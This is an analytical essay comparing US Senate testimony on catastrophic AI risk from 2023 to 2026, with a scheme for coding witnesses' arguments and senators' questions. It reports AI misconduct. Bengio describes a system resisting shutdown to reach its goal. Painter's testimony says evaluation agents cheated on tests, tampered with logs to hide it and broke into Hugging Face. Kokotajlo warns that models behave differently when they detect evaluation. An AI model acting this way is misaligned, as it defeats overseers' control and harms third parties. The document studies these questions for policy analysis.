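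Bengio also left his explanation of how people might lose control out of the speech. In the written statement, somebody gives an AI system a goal, and the system works out that it can't achieve the goal if people switch it off. This puts it in conflict with anyone who tries to do so, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. In the speech, Bengio mentioned "loss of control of superhuman AIs" and strategies "misaligned with our values and norms", but not these steps, which might have persuaded a doubtful senator. He also dropped a comparison that seems well suited to lawmakers, between writing an AI system's goal and writing a contract, where the other party can exploit whatever the author forgot to specify.

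In his speech, Bengio added a call for action "preferably in the coming months". He also asked the world to spend at least as much on safeguards as on making AI more capable, whereas his written comparison was with the space programme and nuclear technology. The line he attributed to Altman, about AI going "terribly wrong", is also absent from the written statement. He or a helper must have added it after the main text, and there is no written version to check it against.

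### Russell's images and proposals

Russell wrote the longest of the three statements, at roughly 8,500 words excluding notes, while his speech was about 690 words (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Unlike Bengio, he used some imagery in his speech.

Russell's best-known image concerns Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would probably take control. In his written statement, Russell compared the warning to an email from an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in fifty years, to which humanity sent an out-of-office reply. He kept the joke in his speech but called the arrival "impending" and gave no number of years, which made the out-of-office reply harder to understand. He wrote that humanity had "largely ignored" Turing, and said aloud that it had "pretty much completely ignored" him.

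Russell's figure of $14 quadrillion changed more. In writing, he imagined AI raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would mean roughly ten times the present world economy. He estimated the net present value of this, meaning what all the future income would be worth today, at "about" 14 quadrillion dollars. When he spoke, he said "at least $14 quadrillion", which turned a rough estimate into a minimum, and he did not mention living standards. A present value also depends heavily on when the income begins and on the discount rate, and he gave neither in the written statement. The number is better read as an illustration of why investors keep paying than as a forecast.

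In his written statement, Russell proposed a "termination obligation": providers would have to build a demonstrably effective way to stop a system and all its copies, and use it when they detected behaviour such as self-replication. In his speech, he called for "a kill switch" that must be used if a system copies itself or breaks into another computer. He added breaking into computers as a trigger, having listed it elsewhere in the written statement as a reason to withdraw a system from the market. But he left out the requirement to stop all copies, and a switch that stops only the original would be of little use against a system that has replicated itself.

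Several smaller changes also made Russell sound more certain in his speech. He wrote that language models "may absorb" human goals but said that they "probably absorb" them. He also wrote that they were "probably a piece" of the puzzle of general-purpose AI, then dropped the "probably" when he spoke. His written statement included a list of missing breakthroughs and his doubt that more data and computing power would be enough by themselves. He replaced both with a remark that language models are not general-purpose AI. He also moved a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions from a footnote into the speech.

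His speech sounded more reassuring than his written statement in one respect. He told senators that there is "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", but he wrote nothing similar in the statement. He wrote instead that providers must show their systems to be safe before release, and that if they couldn't, "so be it". That requirement does involve a tradeoff, at least until someone learns how to meet it.

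### Written claims that the chairman read out

None of the three July witnesses used the word "extinction" in his opening statement. Russell had written of risks "up to and including human extinction" and quoted the 2023 public statement on extinction risk that all three had signed. Amodei had referred to the same document without using the word, describing the risks as "a challenge humanity should not neglect". Blumenthal used the word before any of them spoke, when he told them in his opening remarks that their testimony had reinforced people's fears, including fear of "potentially even human extinction".

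Blumenthal, the chairman, had evidently read the written statements closely. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, he attributed the speed of AI progress to the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms, the three factors that Amodei would then leave out of his speech. He also described an AI system "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". This is very likely Bengio's scenario with an important change, since in Bengio's version the resistance can arise without anyone programming it.

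After the speeches, Blumenthal told Russell he had found an anecdote in Russell's written testimony and read part of it aloud. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Lord Rutherford was asked about atomic energy and dismissed the idea as "moonshine". Russell had not mentioned Rutherford in his speech, so the anecdote is in the spoken record because the senator read it.

Blumenthal also used the anecdote to make a different point. In Russell's version, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the remark in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that experts can be proved wrong about a dangerous technology within hours, so it is better to prepare too early than too late. Blumenthal left Szilard out and cited the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing as proof that "we know how to do big things". He then returned to the danger, replacing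 Russell's email from the aliens with a blaring siren. Researchers should cite the written statement for Russell's anecdote and credit Blumenthal for the version spoken at the hearing.

Senators may also have learned things from witnesses outside the speech and the written statement. Amodei offered any interested senator a private briefing on the biological research. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal, the chairman, mentioned an earlier conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its models. So the omission of a claim from the speech doesn't show that the chairman was unaware of it.

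### Kokotajlo in three layers

Daniel Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His testimony is available as a full written statement, the text of his five-minute talk, and a video. He posted the text of the talk two days after the hearing, with links to the written testimony and the video above it.

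The posted text has about 940 words. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for a prepared speech, it would take more than six minutes to read. Finishing in five minutes would require about 188 words a minute. He may have spoken fast, run over or skipped something, and the video would show which. The text has no false starts or interruptions, so it looks more like a script than a transcript. It is good evidence of what he planned to tell senators and what he later wanted the public to read.

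When the same number appears in several layers of the record, the event, the date and the hedge should be compared along with it. Kokotajlo wrote that AI companies might automate the whole process of AI research "any year now", and that he "personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". He was estimating the chance of automated research, not of a catastrophe. But he also called this kind of automation "a recipe for disaster", so a hurried summary could easily report the 50% as the chance of a catastrophe.

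He also cited "recent estimates" that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting the share to something like 10 per cent. This would reduce the computing power for research by about four-fifths and free about 40 per cent of each company's total for other uses. The estimates are secondhand, and he didn't say in the talk who made them, so a reader who wants to rely on them should look for a source in the written testimony.

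Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park while the park refused to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs. Chris Painter of METR sat on the same panel, so any correction or agreement from him would be better evidence on this point than a second document from Kokotajlo.

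Misuse can be marked as dropped from the witness's speech only if it appears in the written testimony.

### What the written answers of May 2023 added

Witnesses have more time and usually more help when they answer questions for the record than when they speak at a hearing, so their written answers can fill gaps the hearing left. After the May 2023 hearing, four senators sent Altman ten numbered questions. He answered them in a letter dated 22 June, 37 days after he testified (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*).

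Senator John Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman gave no such list but described how OpenAI decided. A safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have much greater or newer abilities than earlier ones. Models technically similar to those already released did not go to the board. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as how often a model must refuse a type of dangerous request. At other times, staff judged whether their understanding of the risk had "converged" to a stable point. Kennedy learned that OpenAI had no single pass mark in 2023, which was more useful than a general assurance that it tested carefully. Altman also attached OpenAI's System Card for GPT-4, a report on the model's dangers and the company's precautions, which fills sixty pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee's May print.

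Altman was more specific about liability in his letter than in his testimony. Durbin reminded him that he had called for "a new framework" at the hearing and offered to help develop it. Altman replied that the framework should divide responsibility between AI services, the companies that build on them, and users, according to what each controls. A court might ask whether the developer had stated which uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had worked around them. He warned that rules could be too strict or too lax. The principle is defensible, since a company can't control everything its customers do, but it would shift some liability for harm away from OpenAI.

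In his written answers, Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", rather than for AI in general. He meant models likely to exceed those that developers had already shown to be safe, but he left open how to define them. He sent Kennedy and Durbin identical paragraphs although their questions differed, so the two answers count as one statement of policy, quite possibly drafted by the company. Written answers are stronger evidence of what a company will stand by than of what its head would have said unprepared.

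Written answers also depend on what senators choose to ask. Four of the ten questions concerned creative work and copyright, and none mentioned extinction or loss of control. Blumenthal kept the record of the July hearing open for two weeks, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's table of contents lists no written questions or answers, so there is no later letter explaining why Amodei left out the slowdown.

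### Why witnesses leave things out

Lack of time is a good explanation for what Bengio left out of his speech. He had to cut almost nine-tenths of his text, and he made strong proposals when he had more time during questions. He told Blumenthal that governments could stop further releases of large pretrained models. He then made a proposal from his written list, to restrict social media accounts to people who had identified themselves, ideally in person. A reader can test this explanation by checking whether a witness makes an omitted claim when given more time.

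Amodei's tests for autonomous replication and his condition about safeguards pass that test. But time alone probably doesn't explain why he left the slowdown out of his opening. The sentence has 45 words, which take about 18 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and he spent 127 words describing Anthropic's research and the launch of its model Claude 2. He also didn't raise the slowdown when Hawley asked what Congress should do, though confirming that he never mentioned it at the hearing would require checking all the question rounds. Kokotajlo included a proposal to slow the race towards automated research in his five minutes. By then, he noted, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", so the idea had become much easier to voice than in 2023.

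A witness may also cut material to suit the audience. Senators can act on a bioweapons threat more readily than on growth rates for algorithms, which would explain why Amodei kept the threat and dropped the growth rates. He also pointed out twice that Blumenthal had already mentioned something, and a witness has less reason to repeat what the chairman has said. Kokotajlo referred to the Hugging Face breach and its investigation four times, which fits a hearing about attacks by AI agents. A witness who cut claims to suit the audience should restore them when speaking to engineers or to a different committee in the same period.

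In the claims they repeated aloud, Amodei and Russell more often dropped conditions and words like "probably" than added them, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply being cautious. A witness might still leave out a single quotable sentence from caution. "AI company head says AI may have to slow down" would have made an easy headline in July 2023, while the same thought on page 5 of a written statement was less likely to attract a reporter. Lawsuits can also make witnesses cautious. Liu reported that an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach the day before the September 2026 hearing. A company's lawyers might well advise its witnesses to say little in that situation, but attributing an omission to such advice would require evidence that the advice came first.

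A company head acting out of self-interest would drop proposals that burden his own company and keep those that burden others. Some of Amodei's cuts fit this pattern. He left out the slowdown, testing during development, and the written sentence saying that companies like his "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards". But he still asked senators to make every new model pass safety tests before release, which would bind Anthropic too, and he dropped the argument about adversaries, one of the best defences his company had for building AI at all.

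Bengio, who had no AI company to protect, also left his harshest measures out of his speech, so witnesses evidently can drop severe proposals without a commercial motive. Commercial interest may still have influenced Amodei, but the omission is weak evidence of it, particularly since he had put the sentence in a public document under his own name. It would help to compare the speeches and written statements of more company heads and academics who had made similarly severe proposals in writing. If the company heads dropped them much more often, commercial interest would become the more likely explanation. For Amodei, the best evidence would be an early draft of the speech, which would show whether the slowdown was ever in it and what replaced it.

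## Identifying which steps of the risk argument a witness kept

Comparing a speech with the written statement shows what a witness cut, but not what is missing from both. A reader can find those gaps by checking each text against the five steps of the catastrophic-risk argument: (1) capable AI will arrive soon, (2) it could be misused or have unintended aims, (3) there is no reliable way to prevent this, (4) the harm would be vast and irreversible, and (5) only law can restrain competition.

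A step counts as stated if the witness asserts it, even briefly, and as denied if the witness asserts the opposite. It counts as implied if something else in the testimony makes little sense without it, and as missing otherwise. Step 2 needs separate marks for misuse (2M) and loss of control (2L). Readers will probably disagree most about which steps are implied, because they may be tempted to credit witnesses with arguments they know the witnesses have made elsewhere.

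### Altman's licence

Durbin remarked at the May 2023 hearing that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman had just suggested, in the words of the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Requiring a licence for development is a severe measure, and Altman gave almost no reason for it. He spoke of "serious risks" and "potential downsides" without naming any. He also said that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks". Of the five steps, he implied only the first, since a capability threshold makes sense only if more capable models are on the way.

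Altman's written statement is much longer and adds a little more detail. It has separate headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. Most of these are poor reasons to license by capability, because a weak model can leak personal data as easily as a strong one, and by his own figures GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its weaker predecessor to produce factual content. He mentions the dangers that would justify a capability threshold only in passing. Outside experts had tested GPT-4 for information about "conventional and unconventional weapons", which concerns misuse. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested its "ability to carry out certain autonomous actions", which concerns loss of control, though few senators would have recognised it. His 47th reference was to an OpenAI essay from February 2023, in which the company said it would operate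 as if the risks were existential.

Blumenthal then quoted Altman's own description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". He said that the technology could go "quite wrong" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman added that significant harm to the world could happen in "a lot of different ways", but he didn't describe any of them.

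A senator read Altman's old warning aloud, and Altman neither repeated nor withdrew it, so it would be wrong to write that he warned the Senate of extinction. The threshold assumes that danger rises with capability, so a charitable reader could say that it contains the argument, but nobody can decide where to set it without knowing which danger it should catch. A model might help somebody make a pathogen well before it could copy itself to another computer, or the other way round.

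### Marcus and Montgomery

Marcus argued from the failures of existing systems. A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents so she could travel with a 31-year-old man. He moved from such cases to warnings of persuasive lies on a scale "humanity has never seen before" and a threat to democracy. In support of these claims, he told Hawley that the appendix to his statement included a newspaper article and an unpublished research paper on chatbots that changed their users' opinions.

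He stated step 3 more strongly than anyone else at the hearing, saying that even the makers of these systems "don't entirely understand how they work" and that nobody could guarantee the systems were safe. He also stated step 5, citing the competition between search engines that had led Alphabet to rush out products. He came close to step 4 when he said that bad decisions about social media had "got locked in" and that choices about AI might have effects for centuries. But he rejected step 1. When asked about jobs, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, was not close, and guessed that it was 50 years away.

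Rejecting step 1 changes what step 3 means. Marcus thought the systems were unsafe because they were bad at their work, whereas the catastrophic-risk argument is about systems that are very good at it. An invented newspaper article is little evidence that a more capable system would resist being switched off. Both worries support testing before release, which helps explain how he and Altman could agree on so much that morning. But if models stopped inventing articles, Marcus would lose some of his best evidence, while the case for worrying about loss of control would be no weaker.

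Montgomery told senators that "at its core, AI is just a tool", and she based her policy on that premise. Since a tool does nothing until somebody uses it, Congress should write rules for particular uses, "not regulating the technology itself". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, and companies would have to test those for bias and disclose when a customer was talking to a machine. She also said, "These systems are within our control today, as are the solutions." That denies step 3, but only for the systems of 2023, for which it was a defensible claim. Montgomery applied the word "tool" to AI in general, whereas Altman had applied it to GPT-4 and similar systems, so her whole proposal depends on future AI also being just a tool.

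She told Durbin that the point of risk is "the point at which technology meets society". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and no customer had deployed them. A defender of her position could answer that running thousands of agents through hacking tests is itself a high-risk use, which the law could list. That seems right, but such a rule would apply inside the laboratory before any product exists, and would look a lot like regulating the technology.

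### The insiders of September 2024

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that the leading companies were serious about building AGI. She said many of their staff expected it within ten or twenty years, some within three, and that many of the same people thought it could at worst lead to human extinction. Companies often objected that the science of AI safety was too young for regulation. Toner argued that if nobody yet knew how to make such systems safe, and market pressure drove the companies' decisions, their promises to be careful gave little assurance. These claims cover steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, but her opening statement did not explain how a very capable system would kill people.

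William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied that step. He described AI systems that might carry out cyberattacks by themselves or help people create biological weapons. He thought it plausible that AGI would be built in as little as three years, and said that nobody knew how to keep it under control. A panel can therefore give a committee a more complete argument than a single witness does, so it helps to mark the panel as a whole as well as each witness.

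The other two witnesses relied on fewer steps of the argument, and neither's case depended on AGI arriving. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, called voluntary self-regulation a myth and pointed senators to bills they had already proposed. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, concentrated on how developers should document and evaluate their systems.

### Omaar and West

Omaar (2023), a sceptic and policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave the Senate a fuller account of how AI might destroy humanity than Altman had. In her written statement to Schumer's forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023, she defined existential harm as harm that would annihilate humanity or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and set out three hypothetical routes to it. An AI system with the wrong aims might launch weapons, or refuse to. Terrorists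 might use an AI system to design a pathogen. A system that could locate a rival's nuclear forces might make war more likely by upsetting the balance of deterrence, even if it worked as designed and nobody misused it. This last route fits neither half of step 2, which is a weakness in the five-step scheme.

She objected mainly to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised, and to the habit of expecting doom from new science. She compared it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had evidence against that specific danger. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. There is no comparable record for machines more capable than people. Criticising the name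 given to a danger also does not refute any of the five steps.

Omaar did not conclude that legislators could ignore the risk. She wrote that experts disagreed and that policymakers couldn't know which group was right. She also conceded much of step 3 in passing, when she endorsed the criticism that AI safety research was still "nascent" and that a scientific panel on it might find only a "brittle consensus". She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), that would define AGI, devise tests for it and plan a response, with companies taking part voluntarily. This is a sensible response to doubt about step 1 if people would still have time to act after the institute detected something.

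Sarah Myers West's Senate Banking testimony of June 2026 was about a different harm. AI Now (2026), the research institute she helps to lead, summarised it as an account of the risks that the AI industry poses to the economy and the public "whether or not there is an AI bubble". This argument doesn't depend on AI becoming very capable, so the usual objection to step 1 doesn't apply. A reader should record the catastrophic steps as missing from the summary, but West's choice to discuss economic harm at a hearing about affordability is no evidence that she thinks catastrophe is impossible.

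### Painter and Ohm

Earlier witnesses had to predict incidents, but by September 2026 a witness could describe one that had happened. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators they needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". According to Liu, Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to conceal it, including by interfering with logs. Breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

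A count of the agents in the incident needs to specify whether it covers those that OpenAI launched, those that talked to each other or those that attacked, because the agents that attacked were only 7 per cent of those launched. Kokotajlo told the same hearing that the swarm was "about a thousand strong", while Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents on the message board.

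Ohm, the law professor on the panel, asked for strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took reasonable care. He explained that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to provide when an agent chose the act. His proposal does not depend on a forecast or a view about extinction. Liu quotes him on the danger of waiting for a complete law "springing like a pain from the heads of Congress", but he very likely said "like Athena", the goddess who sprang fully grown from the head of Zeus. The wording can be checked against the video.

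The table covers opening statements, except in four rows. Omaar's row is based on her written text, West's on AI Now's summary, and Painter's and Ohm's mainly on Liu's report. If a row doesn't list a step, that step is missing from the material the row covers.

| Witness | Steps | Harm that stands for the rest | Analogy | Number | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Implied 1 | None named | Printing press | Six months of testing GPT-4 | Licences above a capability threshold |
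| Marcus, 2023 | Stated 2M, 3, 5; implied 2L, 4; denied 1 in answers | Lies that undermine democracy | Bulls in a china shop, clinical trials, CERN | 50 years to AGI, in answers | Independent tests before release |
| Montgomery, 2023 | Implied 2M; denied 2L, 3 | Bias and deception | A tool | None | Rules for each use |
| Amodei, 2023 | Stated 1, 2M; implied 2L, 3, 4 | Biological attack | Cars and aircraft | Two to three years | Tests before release |
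| Bengio, 2023 | Stated 1, 2L; implied 2M, 3, 4 | Rogue AI | None | Safeguard spending at least equal to capability spending | Limits on risky systems, international rules |
| Russell, 2023 | Stated 2L; implied 1, 3, 4, 5 | Machines taking control | Alien arrival | $14 quadrillion | Kill switch |
| Omaar, 2023 | Stated as hypotheses 2M, 2L, 4; implied 3 | Weapons, pathogens, nuclear war | Large Hadron Collider, SETI | None | Institute to detect AGI |
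| Toner, 2024 | Stated 1, 3, 4, 5 | Extinction | None | Ten or twenty years, perhaps three | Transparency, outside audits |
| Saunders, 2024 | Stated 1, 2M, 2L, 3; implied 4, 5 | Cyberattack, biological weapons | None | Three years | Outside testing, protection for whistleblowers |
| West, 2026 | None | Economic damage | None | None | None |
| Painter, 2026 | Stated 2L; implied 3 | The Hugging Face breach | None | 10,000, 1,200 and 700 agents | Better anticipation of incidents |
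| Ohm, 2026 | Stated 2L | Injury, death, damaged infrastructure | Athena, probably | None | Strict liability |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Stated 1, 2L, 3, 5; implied 4 | Undetected misalignment | Jurassic Park | 50% by end of 2028, for automated research | Transparency, less computing power for AI research |

### Misuse in place of loss of control

When a witness talks about terrorists and pathogens, legislators can identify the perpetrators, the victims and the agencies that already deal with such threats. Legislators don't have to believe that software could have aims to take the risk seriously. Amodei's biological forecast in 2023 had this advantage.

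The substitution makes the argument easier to rebut. A sceptic who shows that attackers could already find the dangerous information elsewhere has answered only the misuse argument, but an audience that has heard nothing else will think he has answered the whole case. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos described a misuse case that supports only a narrow conclusion. In his account, reported by Liu, an AI system guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. This strongly supports helping small utilities with basic security, but has almost no bearing on the risk of systems escaping their makers' control.

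Politicians also conflate the two dangers. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell described an OpenAI model that "broke out of the sandbox", and in her next sentence said that AI can design viruses and biological weapons. The breach involved no pathogen, and a person can use a model to design one without the model escaping its sandbox.

### Borrowing a regulated industry

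Comparing AI to drugs, aircraft or nuclear power lets a witness explain much less, because legislators know that these industries are regulated and still operate. But each comparison depends on a fact about the older industry that may not hold for AI.

Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release in something like a clinical trial. Trials are informative partly because a drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Kokotajlo warned that AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that good behaviour in a test would soon be "almost no evidence" of good behaviour elsewhere. If he is right, such a trial would reveal little about the risk of losing control of AI. It could still detect the problem that worried Marcus, because a model that invents legal cases will probably do so in a test too.

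After the Hugging Face breach, Common Dreams reported a proposal by two outside writers, Arnold and Llerena, for a federal investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes and can subpoena evidence. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", which is a good reason to want such a body. But flying became safe over decades in which investigators learned from one crash after another. Someone who accepts step 4 thinks the worst AI accident might leave nobody to learn from it, so investigation can only be part of the answer.

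Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as proof that countries had built something similar before. Its inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to copy, unlike AI models. He partly addressed this difference by pointing to the limited supply of advanced chips, which a regulator could track while a company trains a model. Once training ends, the model is a file that a thief can copy. The agency's inspections also guard against governments diverting material to weapons, so they are a precedent for controlling misuse but a poor one for controlling a system that acts by itself.

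Sometimes the audience misunderstands the comparison. Marcus suggested an international body like CERN, devoted to AI safety. Durbin took CERN to be "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose", and then asked how such an authority could regulate fairly, although CERN does research and has no regulatory role. Seven months later, Omaar used CERN as her example of a false alarm.

### Citing authority

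A senator with a few minutes can notice who says that methods for controlling AI don't work, but can't check whether the claim is true. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." That is first-hand evidence about how one person at the company works, and it would be useful even to someone who doubted the rest of the speech. Kokotajlo also quoted Selsam's prediction that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", but the quotation doesn't give Selsam's reasons, which a listener would need to judge the prediction.

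Toner's report about insiders is strong evidence for her claim that some people building AI privately took extinction seriously while the public heard marketing. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because colleagues who talk to each other every day don't arrive at their estimates independently. Another witness can also answer an appeal to worried experts simply by citing experts who aren't worried, which leaves the committee in the position Omaar described, unable to tell which group to believe.

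### Citing an incident in place of a forecast

An incident removes the easiest objection to testimony about AI risk, that the danger is science fiction. Painter could count the agents that had already coordinated, cheated and hidden what they had done, so he didn't need to persuade anyone that agents might do so. An incident also lets legislators ask witnesses what happened, when it happened and who knew, which are questions they are good at asking.

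The missing inference is from this event to a much worse one. Axios called the breach a "warning shot" a month before the hearing, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Calling the breach a warning shot implies that something more dangerous will follow. A sceptic can read the same facts as support for the objection to step 4, because the accident was small, people discovered it, and there was time to respond. Choosing between these readings requires a trend, and Hobbhahn offered one when he said that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than researchers were improving the tools to monitor and control them.

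The attempts at concealment seem to matter more to the argument than the break-in itself, because they bear directly on whether monitoring will work. They are also awkward evidence, because people can study only the attempts that failed. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim worried about incidents that nobody outside the companies had heard of.

### Whether shortening hides the argument

Critics can charge that a shortened argument misleads. A company head who asks for regulation without naming the danger looks responsible and avoids frightening customers, while legislators vote on a measure whose real purpose they haven't heard. This criticism has some force against Altman, who had named the danger in writing years earlier but answered a question about jobs when a senator read him the sentence. It applies much less to Amodei, who had put his awkward claims in his written statement, and not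 at all to Toner, who said "extinction" in her opening.

Legislatures vote on measures such as a testing rule, a liability law or a duty to report, not on a five-step argument, so members who disagree about extinction can vote for the same measure. The September 2026 hearing supports this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) led with Hawley's plan to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, a position at odds with much of his own party. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* also gave liability a central place. Ohm's proposal passed from witness to senator to newspaper because it was short and complete.

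Whether the steps a witness kept support his request matters more than how many he kept. Ohm kept one step, that agents can cause damage no human intended, and his request that the law settle who pays follows from it. Saunders kept nearly all the steps. Altman's request for a licence doesn't follow from anything in his opening statement, so a senator who supported it could not have explained what a licensed company must prove. The reason he needed was in his written statement, in a 37-word sentence about testing more powerful models for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". Reading it aloud would have taken him about fifteen seconds.

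## Inferring lawmakers' assumptions from their questions

After the opening statements, lawmakers decide through their questions which parts of the risk argument a hearing will discuss. Their questions are also evidence of their priors, meaning what they took to be true before the witness spoke. A senator who asks how to license AI, for example, probably already believes it is dangerous enough to need a licence. But members also ask questions for reasons that have little to do with belief, so it helps to record what they asked before guessing why.

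### Coding the questions

The procedure needs only a transcript that names the speakers.

1. Divide the question rounds into lines of questioning. A line is everything one member asks about one point during one turn, whether one witness answers or all of them do. Leave out opening statements, jokes, thanks and rhetorical questions that no witness had a chance to answer.
2. Record the topic, meaning what the member asks the witnesses to talk about.
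3. Record what the member takes for granted, with the words that show it.
4. Record whether the member follows up, meaning that a later question depends on an earlier answer.

Senator Lindsey Graham's questions about licensing in May 2023 are a simple case. Just before asking them, he said "you just can't go build a nuclear power plant", which shows he took for granted that AI is similar enough to nuclear power to need permission in advance. Once Sam Altman had accepted the idea of a licence, Graham asked whether an agency should be able to take it away.

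Two readers won't always agree on where one line ends and the next begins, so a second person should code the same transcript.

### What senators asked about in 2023

By this rule, the Senate Judiciary Committee's print of the May 2023 hearing has 42 lines of questioning from 13 senators, and the committee's July print has 20 from four. Members had seven-minute turns at both hearings.

| Topic | May | July |
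|---|---|---|
| Rules, licences, agencies and international bodies | 15 | 2 |
| Elections, manipulation and harmful content | 4 | 4 |
| Privacy and children | 4 | 2 |
| Company power and finances | 4 | 1 |
| Liability and Section 230 | 3 | 1 |
| Testing, transparency and incident reporting | 3 | 3 |
| Bias, policing and military use | 3 | 0 |
| Copyright and local news | 2 | 1 |
| Pausing development, advanced AI and loss of control | 2 | 2 |
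| Jobs and working conditions | 1 | 1 |
| Rival countries and the chip supply | 1 | 2 |
| Open release of models | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 20 |

Another coder might split Senator Marsha Blackburn's questions about songwriters into three lines, or merge some of Senator Jon Ossoff's. That would change the totals by a few, but rules would very likely still have by far the highest total in May.

Blumenthal opened the July hearing by saying he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". He had stopped asking whether to create one because he had made up his mind, so the fall from 15 lines about rules to two doesn't mean that senators had lost interest in rules.

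The topics of lawmakers' questions are a poor guide to how often catastrophe came up. In May, two questions mentioned AI ending humanity or killing everyone. Blumenthal's question to Altman about his biggest nightmare belongs under jobs, and Kennedy's question belongs under rules. The two May questions about pausing development and advanced AI didn't mention catastrophe. Hawley listed the harms as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and damaged elections, asked, "Did I miss anything?" and then asked whether the witnesses supported the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

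In July, two lines of questioning concerned AI that people could not control, both from Blumenthal. Catastrophe came up in about 5 per cent of the lines in May and 10 per cent in July, but the counts are too small for the difference to mean much. No senator used any of the four lines to ask a witness how the catastrophe would happen.

Near the end of the May hearing, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that the hearing had mostly covered current risks and called this appropriate, but he asked senators to spend time on longer-term risks too.

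### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal's question about Altman's biggest nightmare is the best evidence in the May hearing record of how a lawmaker's assumption can redirect testimony. Blumenthal read out Altman's old sentence about superhuman machine intelligence and the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called that effect "really my biggest nightmare, in the long term", and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern.

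Altman could answer the second part of the question without answering the first, and he talked about jobs for several minutes without naming a nightmare. Blumenthal then invited the other two witnesses to respond to "those questions". Montgomery began with "On the jobs point" and described IBM's training courses, so an exchange that had started with a sentence about human extinction was now about skills.

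After giving his own view on jobs, Marcus returned to the question of Altman's worst fear. He said he did not think it was employment, and called it "germane to find out" what it was. Blumenthal asked whether Altman wanted to respond. Altman spoke briefly about jobs again, then said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal thanked him, said he hoped other companies would follow his example, and gave the floor to Hawley. No one asked the obvious next question, which was what harm Altman meant and how it would come about.

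It is unclear whether Blumenthal really thought Altman had meant jobs, but job loss was clearly a fear of his own. In his opening remarks, before any witness spoke, he said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. In July, after a good deal of testimony about worse dangers and with three written statements about catastrophe in front of him, he again called job losses "one of potentially the worst nightmares that we have".

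It's less clear that Blumenthal misunderstood Altman. Late in the May hearing he mentioned talking to Altman privately, and said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He may have brought up jobs as a polite way out of an embarrassing quotation, or to connect the topic to something voters would understand. The exchange therefore supports the claim that he ranked jobs very high among the dangers of AI in May 2023, but not that he had never considered extinction.

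### Questions that drew out the argument

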